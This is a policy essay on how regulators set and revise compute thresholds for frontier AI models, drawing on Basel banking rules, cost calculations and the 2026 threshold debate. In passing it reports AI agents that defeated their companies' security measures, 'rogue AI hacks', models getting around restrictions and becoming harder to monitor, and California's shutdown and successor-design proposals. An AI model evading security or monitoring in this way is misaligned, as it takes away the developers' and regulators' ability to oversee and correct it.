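A compute-based default can apply before anyone has evidence about a model's capabilities. This matters because, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out, some capabilities appear unexpectedly as models grow.

The strongest reason to doubt the premise is that a default protects people only from models above the threshold. Below it, poor evidence favours the developer, because the model has no extra duties until the Commission can justify a designation. As methods improve, more capable models will also fall below the threshold. *The role of compute thresholds* cites research finding that algorithmic improvements have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train when the AI Act entered into force in August 2024 would take about 1.2 × 10^24 by December 2026.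 The premise still holds for the largest models, but only if the threshold is kept up to date.

#### Developers know more

Developers clearly have more information about a model than outsiders do. They have its training records, internal test results and versions without safeguards, and their staff use it for months before outsiders see it.

But developers may not know what matters about their models, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI found with Astra. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in the autumn of 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents and about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. A bank knows more than its supervisor partly because it has a long record of which borrowers repaid. An AI developer's advantage is mostly in knowing what its model can do, and it knows far less about how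 likely the model is to cause a disaster. That advantage is still useful, but it is a better reason to let developers assess capabilities than to let them assess risk.

#### Permission draws the knowledge out

If developers could prove good results, those with good results would disclose them, and a regulator could reasonably suspect the rest of having worse ones. Developers with middling results would then want to disclose theirs too, to avoid being mistaken for the worst. In theory, the regulator would learn nearly every developer's results.

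That reasoning assumes that developers can't choose which evidence to show, but a developer can run twenty tests and submit only the eight that went well. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that developers also decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody makes them disclose that these were choices. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. A regulator could go further and require developers to register their tests in advance and submit every result.

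The European experience so far gives the premise little support, since no developer is known to have applied to rebut the presumption. One possible reason is that the duties continue while the Commission decides. Developers may also be reluctant because their most promising argument is that the model isn't among the most advanced, which few companies want to put in writing while they are raising money. They wouldn't have to make that argument if the procedure let them contest one risk at a time.

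#### Regulators can judge the evidence

On paper, the Commission has broad powers to evaluate models. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), it can request the weights, the source code and every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can require the developer to switch off logging so that the developer can't watch the tests. It can also appoint outside experts, after checking whether they had contracts with the developer or its competitors in at least the previous 12 months.

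The Commission needs staff to use these powers. It has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to advise on testing and evaluation, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Even so, in November three civil-society groups wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties still depend on developers' own declarations, as Uuk reports. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. More staff and money would address much of this objection.

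Rebuttable presumptions wouldn't supply the missing loan history, which is the most serious problem for the whole argument. Suppose a developer claims that each of its models has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and that 20 comparable models are in use for five years, or 100 model-years, without one. If the claim is right, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in that time was about 90%. If the true risk is 1% per year, the chance was still 37%. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore barely distinguish an accurate estimate from one that is ten times too low.

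Ruling out a 1% annual risk of catastrophe per model with 95% confidence would take about 300 model-years without a catastrophe, or 15 years with 20 models. Ruling out a 0.1% risk would take about 3,000 model-years. A bank with 4,000 borrowers in one credit grade collects 4,000 borrower-years of data every year, and next year's borrowers will be much like this year's. But AI models change so quickly that a record from 2026 might be of little use in judging a model from 2029.

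Smaller incidents are more common and could supply some of the missing data. A regulator could count how often models get around their restrictions or help with a prohibited task, and compare the count with the developer's forecast. But the regulator would still need data on large incidents to estimate how often small ones lead to them, just as a bank that knows how many borrowers pay late still needs data on defaults to estimate how many of those borrowers will never pay.

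The Basel Committee bars banks from using advanced IRB for large companies and other banks, partly because these borrowers default too rarely for banks to estimate losses reliably. If supervisors don't trust risk models for rare defaults, they seem to have even less reason to trust them for events that have never happened.

Claims about capability are much easier to check. A developer can forecast a model's scores before training, and the regulator can compare them with the finished model's scores a few months later. After ten models, the regulator would know whether the developer's forecasts tend to be too low. The EU's rebuttal procedure is already mostly about capability, so the EU could start collecting this record with the next notification. The regulator could let a developer with a good record place its own models in capability tiers, but would still decide which safeguards each tier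 requires.

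## Where to set the default

The default rules described so far all start from a compute threshold, which is 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 FLOP in the three American states. Calibration means choosing that threshold. Dangerous models will fall below a threshold that is too high, while one that is too low makes developers of harmless models pay for unnecessary safeguards. Compute is only a rough guide to danger, so any threshold will produce some mistakes of both kinds.

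Policymakers face a similar choice about when to act. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of how California is implementing its frontier AI law, describes an "evidence dilemma": acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave society open to serious harm.

### The cost of a threshold

Both kinds of mistake fit into one sum:

expected cost = M × D + B × H

D is the expected number of dangerous models below the threshold, and M is the harm from missing one. H is the expected number of harmless models above the threshold, and B is the harm from burdening one. The best threshold depends only on the ratio of M to B.

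Here are ten invented models, with the benefit of hindsight about which were dangerous:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 10^24 | Yes |
| B | 6 × 10^24 | No |
| C | 8 × 10^24 | No |
| D | 1.2 × 10^25 | No |
| E | 2 × 10^25 | No |
| F | 3 × 10^25 | No |
| G | 6 × 10^25 | Yes |
| H | 1.1 × 10^26 | No |
| I | 1.5 × 10^26 | No |
| J | 4 × 10^26 | Yes |

Model A is small because its developer distilled it from a much larger one. Models H and I are large, but their developers used outdated methods. The next table gives the total cost of five possible thresholds, counting the burden on one harmless model as 1:

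| Threshold | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models burdened | Cost if M = B | Cost if M = 3B | Cost if M = 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| 5 × 10^25 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| 10^25 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 3 × 10^24 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If missing a dangerous model is as bad as burdening a harmless one, the best threshold is 2 × 10^26. If a miss is three times as bad, the best threshold is 5 × 10^25. If it is nine times as bad, the regulator should cover all ten models, because the smallest one is dangerous and any threshold low enough to catch it also covers every harmless model in the table. The best threshold changes when the ratio passes 2 and again when it passes 5.

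The thresholds that legislators chose, 10^25 and 10^26, are never the best options in this example. That result depends on the invented numbers, but it has a general cause. A threshold works best just below a dangerous model's compute, because lowering it further only adds harmless models until it reaches the next dangerous one. For example, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 covers model G without adding any harmless models.

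In practice, a regulator has to work with probabilities, as it does when judging a rebuttal. If five models lie between two possible thresholds and each has a 10% chance of being dangerous, the lower threshold will, on average, catch 0.5 more dangerous models and burden 4.5 more safe ones. It is therefore worth choosing only if missing a dangerous model is more than nine times as bad as burdening a safe one.

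The ratio also depends on what the law requires. Suppose a missed dangerous model does $18 million of harm on average, and a full programme of audits and safeguards would prevent all of it but cost the developer $6 million. The ratio is 3, so the best threshold in the table is 5 × 10^25. Now suppose the law requires only a report that costs $50,000 to write and prevents a tenth of the harm. The avoidable harm from a miss is then $1.8 million, the ratio is 36, and the law should cover all ten models. This is an argument for having at least two thresholds, with heavier duties at the higher one.

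Other parts of a law also affect how much a misplaced threshold matters. The European Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below the EU threshold, and a developer above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption, so both missed models and needless burdens may be temporary. The three American states have neither procedure, so the exact position of their threshold matters more.

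### What makes a threshold conservative

Bank supervisors call an estimate conservative if it errs towards requiring more capital. A conservative compute threshold likewise errs towards burdening harmless models. In the table, a threshold of 3 × 10^24 catches one more dangerous model than a threshold of 5 × 10^25, but burdens five more harmless ones. A regulator who chooses the lower threshold is implicitly treating a missed dangerous model as at least five times as bad as a needlessly burdened harmless one.

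A regulator can also be cautious when estimating the chance that a model is dangerous. With a ratio of 9, the regulator should cover any model with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous. If experts' estimates for a model range from 4% to 15%, a cautious regulator might use 15% and cover the model.

Officials can easily count the same caution twice. One who picks the highest estimate for every model and also inflates the ratio "to be safe" may burden fifty harmless models for each dangerous one without ever deciding that this trade-off was worthwhile. It seems better to use honest probabilities and put all the caution into the ratio, where others can see and debate it.

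### Drift

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed halves every h months, after t months it has fallen by a factor of 2^(t/h).

With h = 8, the compute needed for a given capability halves three times in 24 months, to one eighth. A capability that took 10^26 FLOP in December 2024 would take 1.25 × 10^25 in December 2026, so a new model could have it and still be far below the American threshold. In the invented table, a threshold of 2 × 10^26 FLOP covers model J. Two years later, a developer could build an equally dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the same threshold would not cover it.

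The result is sensitive to h:

| Months for the compute needed to halve | Factor after two years | Factor after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16 | 256 |
| 8 | 8 | 64 |
| 9 | 6.3 | 40 |
| 12 | 4 | 16 |

The nine-month figure comes from research cited in *The role of compute thresholds*. Progress may have sped up since. Cotra and Denain calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did before. But loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, so that number doesn't directly measure h.

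Some of the gains have identifiable causes, such as mixture-of-experts designs. *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a model using an eighth of its parameters for each token matches a dense model trained with about three times as much compute, and that using a thirtieth raises this to about six times. In the post's projection, the compute for a flagship model grows 15-fold between 2026 and 2028, and the sparser design doubles the effect of that growth to 30-fold. A shortage of training data might then reduce the gain to about 20-fold. These are one forum writer's estimates, but they illustrate why h needn't stay constant. A new design can speed up progress for a while, and a lack of data can slow it down.

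Researchers also disagree about how much of the progress comes from algorithms. Some of it comes from better training data, including data that developers pay contractors to write, and some from distillation. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment drafted mostly by an AI model, compares three families of models on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. Gopher, from 2021, needed roughly a tenth of the compute to reach the same scores as two families from 2023, and the commenter found no obvious algorithm that could explain the difference.

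This evidence is thin, but if it is even roughly right, the efficiency gap between two developers can exceed two years of drift. A regulator who wants to catch dangerous models would then have to set the threshold low enough for the most efficient developer, which would burden many harmless models from less efficient ones.

The cause of the drift matters for calibration mainly in the case of distillation. If the parent model was above the threshold, the regulator has had some warning of what the distilled model might do. But a better algorithm could produce a new capability below the threshold with no warning.

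### How many models are above the line

As budgets grow, more models exceed a fixed threshold, even though drift lets dangerous models fall below it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed such thresholds.

Kumar and Manning started by estimating the total compute the world would use for AI. In Epoch AI's database of notable models, total training compute grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023. A separate analysis of chip supply and data-centre construction gave 3.4-fold. They gave the lower figure three times the weight of the higher one, which resulted in annual growth of about 4.1-fold. They then assumed that 40% of the compute would go into training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to uses such as experiments and running models for customers.

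They converted compute into a number of models using a pattern in the data, in which models ten times as large get roughly ten times as much of the total. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, which used 5 × 10^25 FLOP. That share came to about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for six models averaging 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

If models ten times as large get ten times the compute in total, there must be about as many of them as of the smaller models. So whenever the largest training run grows tenfold, a fixed threshold has one more full band of models above it, and the number of new models above the threshold rises each year.

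The size of the largest training run is the least reliable input. Kumar and Manning assumed that it would use between 5% and 50% of a year's training compute, and they gave more weight to lower shares for 2025 onwards because they expected more companies to train at the largest scale.

| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
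| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

These numbers aren't forecasts of how many models each law will cover. The database leaves out less prominent models, which makes the count too low, but it also includes models that their developers may never offer in Europe or America, which inflates it. The numbers also exclude companies that modify someone else's model, though a law may cover them.

By late 2026 the number of models above 10^26 FLOP seems to have grown more slowly than this. A steady rise from 2 to 81 would have reached about 11 in December 2026, but the projections that Crowell & Moring cited were for only a handful that year. The same projections then rise steeply enough to fall within Kumar and Manning's interval at the end of 2028. Nobody has an exact count, because developers seldom publish how much compute they use.

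A low count of models above the compute threshold isn't necessarily reassuring. Kumar and Manning modelled the growth of compute, but a developer that improves its methods instead of using more compute may never cross 10^26 FLOP. A regulator who judged progress by this count might see little change in a year when capabilities rose quickly.

### Fixed, indexed and relative thresholds

A legislator can leave the threshold fixed, lower it on a schedule to keep up with better algorithms, or define it relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning studied a relative threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest.

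The fixed and indexed thresholds in the table start at 10^26 FLOP, and the compute needed for a capability is assumed to halve every eight months. The relative threshold is based on Kumar and Manning's figure of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest model of 2024, and on the LessWrong post's guesses of 1.3 × 10^27 for 2026 and 2 × 10^28 for 2028.

| Type | End of 2024 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
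| Fixed | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Indexed to algorithmic progress | 10^26 | 1.25 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| A tenth of the largest run | 3.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^27 |

By the end of 2028, the relative threshold would be more than a thousand times the indexed one. The inputs are rough, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large. The gap grows as the industry advances because the indexed threshold tracks a fixed level of capability, while the relative threshold tracks a model's position among its rivals.

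Whether a regulator should use a falling threshold or a relative one depends on the danger. The ability to help a novice make a known virus favours a falling threshold, because it will probably be about as dangerous in 2028 as it was in 2024. Better models don't make people immune to the virus. With hacking, defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws in their own systems, so a model may be most dangerous while it is ahead of what defenders have. Because this favours a relative threshold, a single number for all risks would be wrong for at least one of them.

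Each type also has practical problems. An indexed threshold soon covers very small developers. If chip prices keep halving every two years, 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP will cost about $240,000 at the end of 2028, which many university groups could afford. Errors in the schedule also grow over time. If lawmakers assume that compute needs halve every eight months and they actually halve every twelve, the threshold will be four times too low after four years.

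Indexing a threshold to the wrong measure can be worse than not indexing it. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, would have applied to some fine-tuned models only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, and it would have raised that limit every year with inflation. At 3% inflation, the limit would have reached $10.6 million after two years, even though falling chip prices were already increasing the amount of compute that $10 million could buy. The bill would have let a state agency set the separate compute threshold from 2027, which could have corrected for this.

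Kumar and Manning's relative threshold covers a steady 14 to 16 models a year in their median forecast, so a regulator would know how many staff to hire. But setting the threshold requires knowing the size of the largest training run, which is usually a trade secret. A rival's larger run could also raise the threshold above a developer's model. This would make it hard for developers to predict whether their models would be covered, and a model could lose coverage without becoming any less dangerous.

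A fixed threshold is the easiest for developers to plan around, but someone must have the authority to revise it, as the attorney general would have had under the early draft of SB 53. A fixed threshold revised yearly is probably good enough for light duties such as reporting. Heavy duties need a more accurate measure than compute, even if the threshold is revised often.

### The dispute of 2026

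When the EU's AI Act was new, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated the cost of reaching each threshold in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* His chip costs were close to Heim and Koessler's, but he added 50% for bugs and failed attempts, which gave about $10 million for 10^25 FLOP and $104 million for 10^26. Few companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, but many had spent $10 million, so Clark predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected.

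Anthropic's October 2026 draft bill for Congress classed models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

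Sacks returned to the point on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal safety legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP used for leading models. The rules would therefore reach developers of much weaker systems, and large laboratories could absorb the cost more easily than smaller competitors.

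Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, disclosed that most of the 2026 Claude models, including some at the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which is awkward for everyone in the debate.

McCandlish and Sacks could both be right about the compute. McCandlish was describing most Claude models, while the LessWrong post's guess of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP was for the largest, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. But the disclosure weakens the conclusion Sacks drew from his figure. If a leading model took 9 × 10^25 FLOP, it exceeds the proposed threshold by only a factor of nine. A threshold high enough to satisfy Sacks would exempt some of the year's most capable models, as even the existing American threshold of 10^26 FLOP does.

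Sacks's argument about cost is stronger. At late-2026 prices, the chips for 10^25 FLOP cost about $3 million, which many start-ups can raise. If complying with the law cost $1 million a year, that would be a third of the start-up's chip bill but about 0.3% of the bill for a run of 10^27 FLOP. The threshold would also probably come to cover many models well behind the leaders, since Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

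The range between 10^25 and 10^26 now contains both some of the best models in the world and a growing number of ordinary ones, and no compute threshold can separate them. A condition on revenue or spending could exempt most of the start-ups, and a capability test could exempt the weak models, whoever made them. Sacks's objection is a good reason to add one of these conditions to a low threshold, but not to raise the threshold.

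All the parties have something to gain. Sacks invests in start-ups, which would bear the costs he describes. Anthropic already pays for much of the testing that its bill would require, so a low threshold would impose similar costs on its competitors. McCandlish's disclosure is harder to interpret. It gives regulators a reason to cover more of Anthropic's own models, which makes it more believable, but it also advertises how efficiently the company trains them while it plans to sell shares to the public. OpenAI had its own reasons to want a stricter law. It had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face break-in (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

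### California's November report

California reviewed its own 10^26 threshold that autumn, shortly after the OpenAI hack. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law, SB 53, did not cover the hack, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this a mistake.

In September Newsom signed California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cites AI agents that defeated their companies' security measures and apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI. The order led to *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report published by the state's Government Operations Agency on 18 November. The agency consulted the state's emergency services office and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

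The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) gives the main recommendations. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, instead of letting each company write its own. Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The main recommendations don't include a new compute threshold, although the report reviewed the existing one.

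The proposals would still change the threshold's role, because standards that apply to every AI company don't need a compute threshold to determine who is covered. Covering every company would remove the danger of missing an efficient model, but it would also put every harmless model under the rules, so the baseline would have to be cheap to meet. Independent testing at every stage is expensive, and requiring it of everyone would be very hard to justify with any reasonable ratio of M to B, so California would probably need a threshold for the testing requirement.

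By contrast, the state would use the shutdown power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong (Johnson, 2026, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). The power places almost no burden on a well-behaved developer until the state uses it, so there is little reason to limit it by compute, as with the FRONTIER Act's emergency power.

California has its own interests. According to the executive order, 32 of the top 50 private AI companies are based there, so the state has more authority over the industry than any other state, but would also lose the most if it drove the industry away. Johnson also notes that many people expect Newsom to run for president. He has presented the recommendations in Washington as a blueprint for legislation, but none of them takes effect until a legislature passes it.

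### How Basel set its standard weights

Banking regulators also set their first risk weights largely by judgement rather than theory. In 1988 the Basel Committee chose five weights, from 0% to 100%. When it rewrote the rules in the early 2000s, it could compare the new ones with the existing system. It aimed to keep the total capital in the banking system about the same while making the weights more sensitive to risk.

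Suppose a bank has €600 million of company loans, all weighted at 100%, which gives it €600 million of risk-weighted assets. The committee proposes weights of 85% for small companies and 130% for unfinished projects. If €200 million of the loans are to small companies, €300 million to larger ones and €100 million to unfinished projects, the new total is €170 million + €300 million + €130 million, which is still €600 million. The weights on some loans have changed substantially, but the bank needs the same amount of capital as before. Another bank with more unfinished projects would need more.

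The committee couldn't predict the combined effect of the changes across thousands of loan books, so it ran impact studies. Banks used the draft rules to recalculate their capital requirements for the loans they held. The committee then compared the results with the existing requirements and revised the draft.

Consultation could change the design as well as the numbers. In December 2014 the committee proposed basing the weights for company loans on the borrower's revenue and debt instead of its credit rating, with weights from 60% to 300%. Banks and others objected, and a year later the committee brought ratings back.

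An AI regulator could run the same kind of exercise. Developers would confidentially report the compute of every recent model, using the same counting rules, along with results from a common set of capability tests and estimated compliance costs. The regulator would then apply several draft thresholds to the list and publish how many models each would cover and how many of those were dangerous according to the tests. These counts would replace the invented figures in the table above.

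It would also measure how the compute needed for a given capability changes over time. Suppose the least compute used by any model that passed a fixed test was 8 × 10^25 FLOP one year and 3 × 10^25 the next. The compute needed would have fallen by a factor of 2.7, halving about every eight and a half months. With a few such results for biology and a few for hacking, a regulator could index each threshold to its own rate of change.

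Learning about models below the threshold is the hard part. Every loan a bank holds has a risk weight, and the bank finds out which loans default. By contrast, an AI regulator that tests only models above its threshold can count the harmless models it burdens but not the dangerous ones it misses, so it could easily conclude that the threshold is too low.

To avoid this, the regulator would have to test a random sample of smaller models. Suppose it tests 20 of the 200 models between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP and finds one that is dangerous. The best estimate is that ten of the 200 are dangerous, but the true number could plausibly be from one to about 50. No regulator now has even a sample that small. A larger one would cost more, and developers below the threshold currently have no duty to take part.

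The regulator would also have to choose a target. The Basel Committee could aim for the existing total of bank capital, which gave banks and supervisors a common starting point. AI has no equivalent total, so the regulator would have to state how many models it would burden needlessly to avoid missing one that warrants the obligations, and defend that ratio in public. Developers would have a reason to exaggerate the burden.

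The last requirement is speed. The committee took three years, from December 2014 to December 2017, to agree on its current standard weights. If the compute needed for a capability halves every eight months, a threshold that was right at the start of such a process would be about 23 times too high at the end. An AI impact study would have to run continuously, adding new figures as developers report each model, and the regulator would need the power to change the threshold within months of seeing them.

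## When one rule covers unlike models

A regulator with perfect data and the power to move a compute threshold every month would still put some harmless models in the same class as dangerous ones. In the table of ten invented models, 5 × 10^25 FLOP is the best threshold if missing a dangerous model is three times as bad as burdening a harmless one. That threshold covers two dangerous models, G and J, and two harmless ones, H and I. The dangerous model A falls below it, along with five harmless models.

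Coarseness is the degree to which a rule treats different risks the same way, and it is a separate problem from bad calibration. If a threshold is badly calibrated, moving it to a better place makes its mistakes less serious overall. A coarse threshold may already be in the best place, in which case moving it would only replace some mistakes with worse ones.

When a coarse rule puts unlike loans or models in one class, the riskiest carries the same obligations as the safest, so a firm can add risk without taking on more obligations. A tiny change can also move a loan or model across a class boundary and remove a large obligation, so a firm gains by making that change even if the risk stays the same. Banks have faced both situations since the first Basel rules of 1988, and economists have measured some of the results.

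### Riskier loans at the same weight

Under Basel I, nearly every loan to a company had a risk weight of 100%. Suppose a bank can lend €100 million to a sound company rated BBB or to a shakier one rated BB. Either loan needs €8 million of capital. If the bank expects to earn €0.8 million a year on the BBB loan and €1.4 million on the BB loan, after funding costs and expected losses, its return on capital is 10% on the first and 17.5% on the second, but its reported capital ratio is the same.

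*Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, 1999), a review of the evidence on Basel I for the Basel Committee, calls this practice "cherry-picking" and describes it as the oldest form of capital arbitrage. Capital arbitrage means exploiting the gap between a portfolio's real risk and the risk that the rules measure.

It is hard to establish how much cherry-picking banks did, because researchers had no direct data on how risky the loans within each class were. They instead inferred each bank's overall risk from its share price. In the review, Furlong found that risk at 98 large American bank groups doubled in 1981–86, when they first faced minimum capital ratios, but that it rose just as much at banks that already had plenty of capital. Sheldon followed 219 banks in several countries as Basel I took effect and found little evidence that the rules had increased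 risk. Neither study controlled well for other influences, and Jackson and colleagues consider the question open.

The rules may have done some good despite being coarse. Major banks' average capital ratio rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996, though market pressure could explain part of the increase.

### The 364-day credit line

The evidence is much better for what happens at a boundary. Basel I split countries into a favoured group, roughly the rich countries of the OECD, and everyone else. A loan to a bank outside the group had a risk weight of 100% if it ran for more than a year and 20% if it ran for less. Shortening a €100 million loan from 13 months to 11 therefore cut the capital requirement from €8 million to €1.6 million. Jackson and colleagues found that, among countries with equal credit ratings, lending to those outside the group was more concentrated in short loans.

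Credit lines provide a cleaner test. A credit line is a bank's promise to lend a company up to a set amount on request. Basel I made banks count half of the unused amount as already lent if the promise ran for more than a year, and none of it if the promise ran for a year or less. An unused two-year line of €100 million therefore required €4 million of capital (half of €100 million, times 8%), while a 364-day line required none.

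Plosser and Santos (2018), in *The Cost of Bank Regulatory Capital*, found little sign of 364-day credit lines before the early 1990s, but they were common soon after Basel I took effect. Among companies whose previous line had run for two years, 17.4% took a one-year line after Basel I, almost as many as the 17.6% that took another two-year line.

Plosser and Santos also compared how the prices of short and longer lines changed, so that anything affecting all corporate borrowing would cancel out. In the three years after Basel I took full effect, the fee on the unused part of a short line fell by about 0.05 percentage points relative to lines of up to three years. The interest margin on the used part fell by about 0.18 points. They found no such change when they compared lines of one to two years with lines of three to four years, all on the same side of the boundary.

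Basel II introduced a charge for most short lines in 2004. Their relative price went back up, and banks issued far fewer 364-day lines. This reversal is the best reason to think the rule caused the pattern. The main weakness is that the sample contains only 36 lines labelled "364-day" from before Basel I. When the researchers used only lines with that label, the effect on interest margins disappeared, though the effect on fees mostly remained.

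The final Basel III rules remove the boundary by merging the two classes, a fix that took regulators more than three decades. According to Clifford Chance's *Implementing Basel 3 final* (2026), banks in the EU, the UK and the US will count 40% of the unused amount of a credit line, whether it is short or long, so both kinds need €3.2 million of capital per €100 million unused.

### Moving loans into a lighter class

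A bank could also keep a risk but change the risk's legal form. In a securitisation, a bank moves loans into a separate company, which pays for them by selling securities to investors. If the investors bear the losses, the bank needs less capital. Suppose the bank moves €100 million of good loans and promises to cover the first €3 million of losses. Basel I required capital equal to the promise, so the bank needed €3 million instead of the €8 million required if it had kept the loans. If the loans are very unlikely to lose more than 3%, the bank has kept nearly all the risk with less than half the capital.

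By March 1998 the ten largest American bank groups had more than $200 billion of securitised assets outstanding, not counting mortgages. That was over a quarter of their risk-weighted loans on average, according to Jackson and colleagues, who add that banks had other reasons to securitise.

Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, studied what this led to in the 2007–09 crisis, using Moody's reports on 938 "conduits", companies that banks set up to buy long-term assets with money borrowed for 30 days or less. The bank usually promised to repay the lenders if the conduit couldn't. A credit guarantee of this kind required as much capital as holding the assets directly. A liquidity guarantee, which lapsed if the assets defaulted, required none in the United States at first and a tenth as much from 2004 ($0.8 million instead of $8 million for $100 million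 of assets).

The relief made sense only if liquidity guarantees were less risky than credit guarantees. But banks defined "default" so that the short-term debt would almost always fall due before the assets counted as in default. The two guarantees therefore covered nearly the same losses.

In January 2007, liquidity guarantees covered 61% of the $1.24 trillion that conduits had borrowed. Large banks with less equity relative to their assets used these guarantees more, but Acharya and colleagues found no such relationship for borrowing without them. Spanish and Portuguese banks, whose regulators didn't allow the capital relief, set up no conduits. This is strong evidence that the capital rule was an important motive.

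Lenders stopped renewing their loans to conduits in August 2007. Everyone with a liquidity guarantee got their money back in full, and the banks took most of the losses, which Acharya and colleagues estimate at $68 billion to $204 billion. Citigroup alone had $93 billion in conduits and $91 billion in core capital. A coarse rule had let banks build up risks with very little capital behind them, and many did so at the same time.

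### Where training compute groups unlike models

Compute thresholds group AI models about as crudely as Basel I grouped companies. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, made the best-known case against them. She argued that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number. Her main evidence was that small models were overtaking large ones. Llama-3 8B, for example, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has over 20 times as many parameters.

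That comparison exaggerates the problem, because parameter count isn't the same as compute. Meta trained the smaller model on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developer used about 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula, Falcon took around five times as much compute, not 20 times. Falcon was also several months older, so part of the gap is drift, which a regulator can correct by lowering the threshold. Only a comparison of models from the same period can show that the threshold is coarse.

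Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, defended thresholds by arguing that frontier language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. This was a good reply at the time, but by 2026 it was only partly true. The strongest models may still be among the largest, but Anthropic has disclosed that it trained some of its frontier models with less than 10^26 FLOP, while outside guesses for the largest run exceed 10^27. Models from the same year can therefore have similar capabilities while differing in training compute by more than a factor of ten, so Hooker's criticism has held up better than the examples she gave for it.

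#### Distilled and combined models

A distilled model's own training compute leaves out most of what went into its abilities. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, describes how a company could use this in Europe by training a large "teacher" with more than 10^25 FLOP, never offering it there, and then selling a "student" that took less than 10^25 FLOP and is nearly as capable. A small model that a university trained from scratch with the same compute as the student might be far weaker.

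Harned also describes an experiment in which researchers had six openly available models read and improve on one another's answers. Together, the models beat GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, on a test of general helpfulness. When a developer merges the parameters of several models, the European Commission adds up their compute. But these researchers didn't merge any parameters, and it isn't clear what a compute threshold would apply to in such a system.

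#### Specialised biology models

The virus-designing model from the earlier example was below the EU and state thresholds but above President Biden's separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) cites this separate threshold in a critique based on Hooker's work. Cohere develops AI models, so it had an interest in the outcome.

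The separate threshold also created a new boundary. Suppose two laboratories each train a model with 6 × 10^23 FLOP, one on 55% biological data and the other on 45%. The first laboratory would have had to report and the second wouldn't, although the second's model might be just as good at designing viruses. A developer could also get under the limit by adding ordinary text to the training data, much as a bank could shorten a loan by a day to avoid a stricter rule.

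#### Compute spent after training

Users can also make a trained model more capable by letting it think for longer or attempt a task many times. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that DeepMind built in 2017. Its final network played at about the level of a human professional, with a rating of 3,055, when it chose moves without searching ahead. With search, the same network reached 5,185, far above any human, without any additional training compute.

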